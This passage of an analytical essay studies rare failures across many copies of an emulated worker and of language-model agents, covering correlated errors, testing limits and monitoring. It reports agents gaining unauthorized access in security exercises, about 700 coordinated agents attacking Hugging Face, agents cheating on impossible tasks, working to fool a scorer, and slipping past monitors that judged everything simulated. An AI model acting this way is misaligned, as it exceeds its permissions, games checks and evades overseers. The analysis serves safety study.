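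A newer version of the experiment supports both the finding and the caution. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same missile specification to AI coding agents using 23 different models and three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 tests. In a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently. Many of the agents had made the same mistake about the smallest circle that contains three points.

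The researchers also tried every group of three programs and took the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419 times. A majority vote could not correct a mistake unless only one of the three programs made it.

The students in the 1986 experiment had different teachers and experience but still misunderstood the same things. Copies of Ruth would share all her misunderstandings, so the mistakes these cause should coincide more often than the students' did. The experiment is weaker evidence about moods, because a program's failures depend almost entirely on its inputs, while Ruth can handle an invoice well at ten in the morning and handle the same one badly at three.

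### When the checkers fail too

Suppose a second copy of Ruth checks every copy's work, and misses a mistake only if it is lapsing itself. The chance that both copies lapse in the same hour is

*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*)

If each copy in a pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour and the failures are uncorrelated, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. A million pairs would then let through about one mistake every 100 hours. With a correlation of 0.01, the chance that both fail rises to about 1 in a million, and the same pairs would let through an average of one mistake an hour.

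In the workforce where each copy has a bad hour in every hundred, about 10,000 copies lapse in any given hour, and their checkers catch all but about 100 of the mistakes. In the workforce where all the copies fail together once in a million hours, about one mistake gets through every 100 hours until the bad hour, when every worker and checker lapses and a million mistakes get through. That averages about one mistake an hour, which might be tolerable if the mistakes arrived singly.

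A checker that starts from the same saved state and redoes the work from the same inputs may catch no errors, because without randomness the computer repeats the same calculation. Knight and Leveson describe a common argument that engineers could test two programs cheaply by assuming that any output on which they agree is correct. Agreement between two copies of Ruth is weaker evidence than agreement between two different bookkeepers, because the copies may have made the same mistake.

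Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 language models write programs for 224 problems several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differed. They then compared the reliability gained from a majority vote with the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Voting among three programs from the same model achieved 27 percent of the expected gain, and voting among five achieved 24 percent. Groups that mixed models achieved 44 percent with either three or five programs.

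Checking by copies can still help, but adding more copies may help less than it would if their errors were independent. A mixed group does better, though its errors are still far from independent. Nogueira and colleagues also found that the programs' failures coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, than on ordinary ones. A similar case in bookkeeping might be an invoice in an unfamiliar currency with a partial refund, where a second opinion would be most useful.

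Shared lapses of attention are also easy to miss. An employer would know within minutes if a million copies refused to work, but if they all skipped the same check, the invoices would still go out on time and the copies' work would match.

Refusals can change which kind of variation an employer prefers. Suppose Ruth would refuse to backdate a contract in 999 hours out of 1,000. A dishonest employer with a million independent copies of her could ask them all and find about 1,000 who agreed. If the copies all acted alike, the employer would usually get a million refusals. A few scattered refusals would only inconvenience an honest employer with a reasonable instruction, since another copy could do the work, but if all the copies refused at once, nobody would be left to do it.

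## Whether saved states, selection and testing would remove the rare states

A sensible employer would choose carefully the moment from which to start a million copies of Ruth. With an emulation, the employer could start her in any saved mood, stop her before the mood changed, and find out in advance what upsets her. Premise 4 assumes that some of the rare states would still occur despite these precautions.

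### Copying one good hour

The fullest plan for using these powers comes from Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. Carl Shulman starts from the fact behind premise 1, that the same worker does much better at some times than at others, depending on fatigue, distraction and boredom. He proposes that an employer should:

1. save the emulation's state regularly;
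2. find the saved state in which it is most productive;
3. start a copy from that state whenever a short task comes up;
4. delete the copy when it finishes, so that a fresh one can use the computer;
5. replace every copy before its experiences change its values.

Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. It could also make workers more trustworthy. Copies of one saved state begin with the same motives and loyalties, so an employer could test some of them thoroughly and have good reason to trust the rest, as long as none ran long enough to change.

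He does not estimate how many copies would still fail, but the earlier example of Ruth's fading mood allows a rough estimate. Of a million copies started at her average of 5, about 440 were at 2 or below after eight hours. If the copies start from a good moment, when Ruth was at 6, only about 72 are that low after eight hours, and on average less than one is after four hours. Starting from a good moment therefore still helps at the end of a working day, but an employer who wanted almost no bad moods would also have to stop the copies early.

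The plan mainly reduces one of the three parts of within-person variance, the part due to inner conditions. A copy that starts rested and stops after an hour has no time to get tired or bored, or to build up a grievance. But it still reacts to situations. A public correction at nine in the morning can still hurt a rested Ruth, though she would probably get over it sooner than if she were tired.

The plan also makes the copies more alike. An hour after starting at 6, their moods have a standard deviation of only about 0.44. If an instruction then lowered every copy's mood by three points, about 2 percent of the fresh copies would be at 2 or below, compared with half of a workforce spread over Ruth's whole range. If it lowered every copy's mood by five points, more than 99 percent of the fresh copies would be at 2 or below at once.

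The employer would also have to be careful about what counts as productive. An hour in which Ruth rushes through forty invoices without checking them might look like her best of the year, and another hour might look good only because the invoices were easy. At one saved state every five minutes, a working year of 2,000 hours would produce 24,000 states, and the best record among them would probably be partly due to luck. But the employer could restart the most promising states a hundred times each, with different invoices, and count the errors, which is impossible with a living bookkeeper.

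### Jobs that take longer than an hour

Closing the year-end accounts takes days, and Ruth has to remember on Thursday what a supplier told her on Monday. If a job takes longer than the productive state lasts, Shulman would let the emulation learn what it needs, save it again, and use copies of the new state for short parts of the job.

The new state would include Ruth's mood and tiredness as well as what she had learned. If the employer saved her straight after three hours on the phone with suppliers, every copy would start out tired from those calls. It would be better to let one copy sleep and save it in the morning. That takes one night of computing, however many copies the employer then makes, so workers on a long job need not start out tired. Long jobs do require at least one copy that keeps its experience, and that copy can drift. If it comes to resent a supplier during the year, all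 the copies made from it will share the resentment.

Hanson answered Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He mainly objected that a workforce of brief copies of one central emulation would innovate much less. People adapt to their jobs, and copies doing different jobs would adapt in different ways. There may be no easy way to merge them afterward into one mind with everything they had learned. An employer could pick the copy that was best on average across all the jobs, but it might be much worse at each job than the copy that specialized in it.

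*The Age of Em* describes a similar trade-off. Hanson calls short-lived copies "spurs" and expects them to cut costs by a factor of two or three but lose chances to learn from their tasks. He still expects them to do most of the work, so he and Shulman disagree less about short-lived copies than about how wide a range of tasks one saved state can cover. In his reply to Shulman, Hanson accepts that copies of one intensely trained emulation would do all the work within some range of tasks. Checking routine invoices seems a likely example. A million copies of Ruth in that job could all start from a state saved on the same morning, and the employer could update that state when the tax rules changed.

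Drift would be harder to avoid in jobs where experience is most of a worker's value, such as negotiating with the same clients for years. Shulman would replace copies after a limited time, but replacing a negotiator with last year's version would lose a year of knowledge about the clients. Keeping her would preserve that knowledge, along with any change in her loyalties over the year. Hanson thinks that finding and removing such differences in values could be quite expensive in general.

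He also argues that genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so employers probably could not get much more loyalty without losing something else, perhaps mental agility. This is a reason to expect some loss, but not necessarily a large one. Evolution did not shape people for the benefit of their employers, and some of Ruth's disloyal impulses may serve her own interests without making her better at bookkeeping.

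### Choosing a more careful or steadier person

An employer could also choose someone other than Ruth. Suppose that a copy fails when its level of care is at 2 or below, three standard deviations under Ruth's average. On a normal curve, these are the 1,350 copies in a million counted earlier. If the employer chose someone with an average of 6 and the same spread, the threshold would be four standard deviations below average, and only about 32 copies would be failing. If they chose someone with Ruth's average but a spread one-fifth narrower, the threshold would be

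3 / 0.8 = 3.75 standard deviations

below average, and about 88 copies would be failing. A person who was better in both ways would have the threshold at

4 / 0.8 = 5 standard deviations

and a million copies would include one failing copy less than a third of the time.

These are large improvements from modest differences between people, but they depend heavily on assuming a normal curve. The table shows the same calculation for two of the other curves from earlier.

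| Curve | Copies of Ruth failing, per million | Average one point higher | Spread one-fifth narrower | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,350 | 32 | 88 | 0.3 |
| Heavy-tailed | 6,900 | 3,100 | 3,700 | 1,600 |
| Skewed toward carelessness | 18,300 | 6,700 | 8,700 | 2,500 |

Choosing someone with a higher average removes about 98 percent of the failures on the normal curve, but only a little over half on the heavy-tailed curve. If the failures have a separate cause, as with Ruth's unexplained drop to 0 in one hour in 2,000, selection might not help. The new person could fail this way just as often, and about 500 copies would still be failing at any time.

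Finding someone with a higher average should be fairly easy. In the invented office, people's averages have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so an average of 6 is about 1.4 standard deviations above the middle. If the averages follow a normal curve, roughly one bookkeeper in 13 averages 6 or higher. A week's ratings would identify most of them, because averages from different weeks correlate highly. But applicants who knew what the ratings were for would have good reason to inflate their own, so the employer would need observers to do the rating.

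Selecting for steadiness is harder. In Henninger's data on mood, most people's standard deviations were between 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone one-fifth steadier than the middle of that range would be at 0.12, which is not unusual. But a week or so of reports predicts the next year's steadiness poorly, so an employer would have to pick someone who looked about twice as far below the middle of the range as they needed to be. If "most people" means two-thirds of them, about one candidate in nine would look steady enough. If it means 95 percent, only about one in 120 would, and the employer would have to screen roughly 1,600 people to find one who was both careful and steady enough. That is not many for a template that someone will copy a million times. These estimates assume that steadiness at work varies between people about as much as steadiness of mood, which nobody has shown.

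Neither measurement shows which curve a candidate follows. To confirm directly that someone fails in no more than 32 hours per million, an employer would need about 95,000 hours without a failure, by the rule of three, or 47 working years. The same test would take an hour with 95,000 copies of the person's emulation, but it could be run only after the scan. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to use people at the peak of their careers. If he is right, the employer would have to choose whom to scan based on a few weeks of ratings, and would get the better evidence only after that person's biological life had ended.

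### Docile people and productive people

Hanson and the economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2016 over what kind of person employers would choose to copy. In his Econlib review of *The Age of Em*, Caplan asked why employers would not mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life." He thought this would overturn most of the book, which predicts how emulations would live from how ordinary people live.

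Caplan also showed what could happen if employers copied ordinary people instead. Hanson's emulations think so much faster than humans that many of their generations would pass in one human year. Caplan supposed that each generation had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humanity's wealth, and got a chance of about 40 percent per human year. That figure implies about 100 generations:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

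The arithmetic is the same as for a rare state in a million copies, except that the chances come one after another instead of all at once. In a shorter post, also on Econlib, Caplan added that the risk would probably rise over time, as the emulations developed an identity of their own. But he did not expect this to happen, because he thought employers would select so heavily for docility that emulations would pose no serious threat.

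Caplan gave his reasons in a later post. He argued that most people would not see emulations as human, so the law would not protect them. Humans would at first control which brains were copied and the copies' living conditions. Employers could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives and see how much they achieved. They could then threaten every later copy with severe pain unless it achieved as much. Employers would have little reason to fear an organized rebellion because they would have bred the emulations for docility.

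Hanson agreed that competition would select the most productive minds. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, he replied that the most productive people he knew were not remotely robot-like. He had read dozens of articles on productivity and found no reason to think robot-like workers were the best in modern jobs, and he asked Caplan for sources. Caplan had checked a sample of pages from Hanson's book, *The Age of Em*, and judged about 80 percent of it wrong. By Hanson's count of the same claims, Caplan disagreed with 63 percent, and would have disagreed with only 31 percent if he had not assumed that emulations would be robot-like.

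In *The Future of Slavery*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson then looked for evidence in research on slavery and personality. He found that owners had usually relied on pain and close control for simple work such as mining and picking cotton. Where slaves had complex jobs or good opportunities for sabotage, owners more often gave them some discretion and let them keep part of what they earned. Hanson expects most emulations to have complex jobs, so he expects employers to rely on motivation. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that this review was too quick and that some of its statements were wrong. It is therefore weak support for a prediction about emulations.

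The personality findings bear more directly on rare states. Hanson found that psychologists group docility with being submissive, dependent and pliant. People with these qualities tend to be more neurotic, which is the strongest of the links, as well as more agreeable and less open. Only the agreeableness suggests higher productivity in most jobs. Neuroticism is the opposite of emotional stability, so a docile person may well refuse fewer instructions on an ordinary day and still be more easily upset. Suppose an employer replaced Ruth with someone whose average level of cooperation was half a point higher but whose spread was one-fifth wider. On a normal curve, the threshold would be

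3.5 / 1.2 ≈ 2.9 standard deviations

below average. About 1,770 copies would be past it, more than the 1,350 expected with Ruth.

The numbers are invented, and an employer could look for someone both docile and calm. A correlation between docility and neuroticism makes such people less common but doesn't rule them out. So Caplan is probably right that employers could find templates far more compliant than the average person. Hanson's evidence suggests that this compliance would be a disadvantage in many jobs, and that compliance on ordinary days poorly predicts behavior in the worst hour of the year. Docility also does little to prevent carelessness. A submissive bookkeeper may be too anxious to query a supplier's invoice and so let a wrong figure stand.

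Competition may not favor the safest minds either. Shulman points out that employers could alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Most changes would probably leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill, but some might raise its output. If a change made workers more productive but slightly more likely to go insane, firms that used it could take business from firms that refused.

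### Testing with copies

Caplan's few dozen copies would show how well a template usually works but almost nothing about its rare states. If 36 copies worked for eight hours each without a defiant act, those 288 hours would let the employer exclude only rates above about one such act per 96 hours.

Larger tests can set a much lower limit on the rate. If a million copies each worked for ten hours without a defiant act, that would be ten million copy-hours, and by the rule of three the rate would be no higher than about 3 in ten million per copy-hour. A workforce of a million would then have at most about 0.3 events an hour, or up to about 600 in a working year. Most offices would find this reassuring, but an employer would want a much lower limit if a single defiant copy could empty the company's bank account.

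A million copies work two billion hours a year, so lowering the limit to one event a year would take six billion copy-hours of testing without an event. In general, an employer has to test for three times as many hours as they want to cover. The test might be practical if the employer could then use the same saved state for decades. If they wanted a new state every year to keep up with the tax rules, tests would take up three-quarters of their computing.

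This assumes that the copy-hours are independent. Suppose the ten million hours consisted of 1,000 staged situations with 10,000 copies in each, and Ruth's reaction depended entirely on the situation. The employer would then have 1,000 independent trials instead of ten million. A clean result would still be consistent with about 1 situation in 330 setting off every copy that met it. The employer would learn more from fewer copies and a greater variety of situations.

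Testers can only stage situations they think of, and they might never think to test how the copies respond to praise. Replaying real working days, including the bad ones, could cover some of the situations they miss. But the first merger or the first fraud investigation would still be new, and ten million hours of handling ordinary invoices without a problem would not rule out anything the copies might do in either situation.

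The copies might also behave well because they thought they were in a test. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe a fictional emulation called Emma, whose makers repeatedly trick her into thinking that she has escaped or been released. They do this because an emulation with its own aims could act loyally in the laboratory just to get out. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some of their time in simulations that they cannot tell from reality. He thinks they would then suspect a simulation in any unusual situation, and that this would make them especially loyal and reliable. If the suspicion lasts, it is useful outside the laboratory too, since a copy that never knows whether a bank account is real has a reason to leave it alone. The suspicion would no longer restrain a copy if something happened that the copy knew no tester could have faked.

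Whenever Emma makes a bad choice, her makers erase her memory, adjust her mind and test her again. This could remove reactions that the other remedies leave in place, including if-then patterns such as Ruth's sulking after a public correction. It also makes the tests less informative, because a mind adjusted until it passes certain tests may still behave badly in other situations. The employer would need new situations for the final round.

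Shulman also suggests observing the emulation software directly. An employer could do this during normal work to stop copies that were entering a bad state, whatever the cause. For example, a monitor might detect 99 percent of such states and wrongly flag 1 percent of normal ones. If 500 of a million copies were in a bad state, it would stop 495 of them, miss five, and also stop almost 10,000 copies that were fine. That many mistakes would be intolerable with human staff, but the employer would only have to restart about 1 percent of the copies from a saved state, so it could accept a monitor that raised many false alarms. Whether anyone could build such a monitor is less clear, because Hanson assumes that brains will still be poorly understood, and the engineers would need many recordings of Ruth's rare states to know what to look for.

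Humans could not supervise the copies directly. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, calculated that if a human owner checked once a day, a typical emulated worker would go three or four years of its own time between inspections. Emulations would therefore have to do most of the supervising, and if the supervisors were also copies of Ruth, they could miss the same things she does.

### Creating and deleting minds

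Some of these remedies would be monstrous if the copies were people in the moral sense. If each test copy ran for one hour, a test of six billion copy-hours would create and delete six billion minds. More realistic tests would be worse, because a tester who wants to know how Ruth behaves after a bereavement has to make some copies of her believe that someone has died.

Bradley and Saad argue that Emma's makers wrong her in ten ways, including by creating her for their own purposes, deceiving her and destroying her copies. The makers cannot claim self-defense, because most of the copies they destroyed threatened no one and they had chosen to create the danger. Keeping backups would not solve the problem, since someone would eventually have to delete those too. Bradley and Saad think that even a 1 percent chance that Emma has interests like a human's would require a justification, given how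 many copies are involved, so their case doesn't depend on certainty that an emulation is conscious. Caplan says emulations would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder, because he doesn't believe they would be conscious at all.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect economic pressure to favor frequent deletion even without testing, because newer minds would earn more on the same hardware. The deleted minds might have existed for only an hour, though they would have adult abilities and could have lived for a very long time. If it is a great loss to die young when one could have lived long, these minds would have an especially strong claim to compensation or more time. But Shulman and Bostrom also say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. If it is another instance, deleting an hour-old copy may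 be more like forgetting an hour than dying.

Hanson expects emulations to take this second view. In *The Age of Em*, they see a copy that ends after a short task as a part of their lives that they choose not to remember. He adds that they could agree to the terms before the copy existed. Shulman's plan also depends on copies accepting deletion. He calls a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims a "superorganism," and argues that such groups would outcompete emulations that wanted to survive. He cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman notes that the survey did not ask about a copy that ends while another carries on. He adds that people could accept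 deletion without thinking they would survive it, as a soldier may accept death for her country.

Bradley and Saad don't think that Emma's consent would excuse her makers. She could not have agreed in advance to the process that shaped her into someone who agrees, and she can't give informed consent while her makers are deceiving her. These objections are strong for Emma partly because her makers built her from thousands of brain scans and then trained her. A faithful copy of Ruth would be different, because Ruth could read the terms before the scan, talk to her family and say no. She could even agree that her copies would sometimes be in simulations without knowing it. She would still find it hard to imagine what she was agreeing to, and Bradley and Saad would want much stronger evidence of consent than for an ordinary job, as doctors do when someone offers a kidney to a stranger.

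Consent also varies within a person. Ruth may be sincerely willing on the day she signs and on almost every other day. But if she would change her mind in one hour out of 2,000, about 500 copies would want to live each time the employer deleted a million spread over her usual range. Starting them from a calm, willing moment would lower the number, but the living Ruth has never faced deletion, so her fifty years provide no record of how she would react as it approached. A copy that wanted to live would have a strong reason to defy its instructions, so deleting copies to prevent defiance could cause it.

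The employer could reduce this danger by letting any copy that objected to deletion retire instead. Hanson expects retirement to be very cheap for emulations that run slowly. If a million copies were due for deletion at the end of each working day and 500 of them objected, there would be 125,000 retired Ruths after a year of 250 working days.

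## Rare conduct across many runs of one language model

Nobody can count the bad hours of a million copies of Ruth, but companies already run very large numbers of copies of a single language model. A language model is a program that writes text a word or part of a word at a time. Some models work as agents, meaning they also operate a computer and can spend hours or days on one task. All runs of a model use the same trained network, so they start out at least as alike as copies of Ruth made from one saved state.

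### Why two runs differ

The model calculates the probability of every possible next word, and the software usually picks one at random using those probabilities. Prompts also differ from run to run, as Ruth's situations do. In a long task, the model's input includes everything it has read and written so far, so two runs with the same prompt become more different after their first differing word. This accumulated input is the closest thing a model has to a mood. For example, a run that has failed at something for ten hours still has a record of those hours in its input.

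Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of randomness in how a model picks each word in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse such requests. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

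Another model judged the answers, and with 10,000 answers per request, even rare errors can distort the results. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of the requests would appear to have produced harm when none had. But it flagged only 17.9 percent of the requests for Olmo. If its false-alarm rate was the same for every model, that rate was at most about 1 in 50,000, so most of Llama's increase is probably real.

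Wording had a large effect too. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to get around refusals. Llama's estimated chance of answering a question about spreading xenophobia rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28 percent with the worst paraphrase. A million runs would probably contain no harmful answers to the original and about 280,000 to the paraphrase. An employer who tested one wording of an instruction on copies of Ruth could be similarly wrong about how they would respond to another.

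### Forecasting failures from a small test

A developer may be able to test a thousand queries before releasing a model that will receive billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to extrapolate. For each test query, they estimate the elicitation probability, *p*, which is the chance that one answer to that query shows the unwanted behavior. They convert it to a score:

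*s* = −ln(−ln *p*)

They then take the ten queries with the highest scores and fit a straight line:

ln(1/*n*) = *as* + *b*

Here 1/*n* is the share of queries that score at least *s*, and *a* and *b* are the slope and intercept of the line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect a straight line at the top of many distributions. Solving for *s* gives the score to expect from the worst of *n* queries:

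*s* = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*

The last step converts the score back to a probability, *p* = exp(−exp(−*s*)).

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Written as a power of ten, the probability has gone from 10^−6 to 10^−4, so the exponent has been multiplied by two-thirds. If the straight-line trend continues, each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by two-thirds again. The worst query in 10,000 would have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably not have produced the behavior at all.

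Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more.

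The method, which relied on the ten worst queries, underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a normal curve to all of the scores, underestimated it in 72 percent. The simpler method has the same problem as extrapolating from Ruth's ordinary hours to her worst ones.

One of their experiments comes closer to defiance, although choosing an answer on a questionnaire is still very different from acting on it. They wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points on questions where no instructions in the test set had made the bad choice the more likely one.

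All these forecasts assume that later queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users start asking for different things, and their largest forecasts covered hundreds of thousands of queries rather than billions. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other words.

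Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a chance of 1 in 10,000. Their estimates for 30 percent of their paraphrased requests predicted the worst cases among the other 70 percent well. *SCARCE* (2026) aims to estimate the rate of violations when most users are harmless and a small fraction are trying to cause trouble.

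### The rates that developers report

Before releasing a model, developers usually publish a "system card" describing its tests. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of bad runs that remain depends on the original rate and on how many runs there are. By the rule of three, an act that never appeared in 54,000 independent tasks could still occur as often as once in 18,000 runs, or about 56 times in a million. In a revision six days after the release, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

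Other figures come from secondhand reports. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Claude Mythos Preview attempted something destructive in 0.3 percent of the cases in one part of its testing. If those cases were typical, a million runs would include about 3,000 such attempts. AiNews reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents and found that each of the most common kinds of misbehavior affected less than 1 percent of traffic. One percent of ten million runs is 100,000, so a rate below that limit could still mean tens of thousands of affected runs.

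A rate of zero can be hard to interpret too. According to Transformer, Astra scored 0.0 percent on a test that tempted it to cheat on hard problems. Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate an earlier incident with OpenAI's agents, said he did not find it encouraging that specific misbehaviors had dropped from a high rate to about zero between models. If training had targeted those situations, a score of zero would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in others.

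### The same conduct at very different rates

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published an assessment of incidents in which its agents gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security exercises. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of runs that might have had internet access and found three incidents involving six runs. It later found a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. It also scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

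The rate is about 1 in 69 million across the larger set, or 1 in 23,500 counting only the first search. The larger set includes many runs that had no opportunity for such conduct. Anthropic also built a simulated replica of the exercise in which one model, Claude Mythos 5, had gone wrong. In the replica, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models took such actions about 30 percent of the time. Conduct that is very rare across hundreds of millions of transcripts can be what a model usually does in one situation. For an employer, the replica's figure matters most if every copy is about to meet that situation.

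The agent in each of the seven runs acted alone, but the runs had a common cause. The same outside company built all the exercises. The agents were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. Four of the runs were repeats of one exercise, and the agents in them attacked the same target.

Anthropic also restarted its models from points in the middle of an incident, which nobody can do with a living person like Ruth. One research model had stopped its attack when it realized that the target was real. In most reruns it carried on, so its good behavior may have been luck. With Mythos 5, the history of the run mattered. Fresh instances that saw single pieces of evidence from the incident, without the earlier steps, were much more likely than the original run to recognize a real system.

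This suggests that a copy can be a useful checker if it has not been through the same events. Anthropic found that some of its automated monitors, which read the agents' reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to conclude that everything was simulated. A second Ruth who reads the invoice herself may catch more than one who reads the first Ruth's explanation.

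In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran security exercises 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a total of 44 runs, but that is too few runs to show that they were safe.

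Seventeen actions scattered at random over 43 runs would typically have affected about 14 runs, but these affected only nine. One agent's sustained activity accounted for most of the actions, so treating them as separate lapses would be misleading. The runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing what it had set up, and later agents found and used them. A mistake in the prompt also led some agents to believe that they could not solve the task within the rules, but others broke the rules even though they had what they needed to solve it properly.

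### Seven hundred agents joining in

The clearest case of shared conduct also happened that July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organization that tests AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a security benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

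METR looked separately at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. About 20 percent were taking part when one agent confirmed an important finding, and participation then rose quickly to more than 90 percent. An estimate of the rate made early that morning would have been far too low by the afternoon.

The rate for the model in general was far below 90 percent. Even if OpenAI had launched only 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers would be 3.5 percent of them. Most of the agents that found the board had received tasks that flaws in the benchmark made impossible to complete as intended. These tasks led them to look for ways to cheat, and the board then brought them together. METR found that agents recognized the attack as outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help them cheat and because they tended to help their peers.

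Some of this depended on the agents being copies. They often seemed to understand one another's messages immediately, even when the messages looked too short to make sense alone. METR suggests that this may be because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. After reading a paper about the benchmark, they also believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and hundreds of them worked on ways to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so much of their effort went into a problem that did not exist. Students in the experiment with 27 missile programs had made the same errors without talking to one another, but these agents shared a mistake even though they could talk.

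The transcripts were too long for METR's staff to read in full, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them. The staff warn that these agents made errors, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact counts.

### From language models to emulations

The probability of rare events is calculated the same way for copied people as for programs, and testing probably has the same weakness for both. Anthropic did not foresee its incidents from testing before release because it had never tried an exercise that looked partly real and could not be solved within the rules.

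Copies of Ruth could influence one another at least as easily, since they would share her memories as well as her habits of thought. It is harder to infer from the agents how strong that influence would be. One researcher told METR that developers had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments so readily. Without such training, Ruth might trust a copy of herself completely or find her unbearable.

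The frequency and distribution of a model's rare behavior are no guide to Ruth's. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that freshly trained models often produce unwanted answers, and that further training then makes those answers rare. Ruth's bad hours did not become rare in that way. Models also have no bodies to tire, so running a million of them through the night would not by itself make them careless, whereas a faithful emulation of Ruth might become careless by four in the morning.

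The incidents of 2026 also involve a different failing, since the agents kept trying to complete their tasks when they should have stopped. An undiligent Ruth gives up too early, so a model's persistence is almost no evidence of how often she would leave a wrong figure uncorrected. The agents were more like a conscientious clerk who falsifies an entry because the accounts have to balance by Friday.

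Finally, the tests gave the models unusual opportunities to misbehave. AISI and OpenAI had switched off safety filters to see what the models could do, and the tasks involved breaking into computers. The rate of ten runs in 122 is therefore not an estimate of how often models misbehave in ordinary office work. Ruth's record, by contrast, covers fifty years of ordinary hours and hardly any in which someone gave her an impossible task and the means to cheat.
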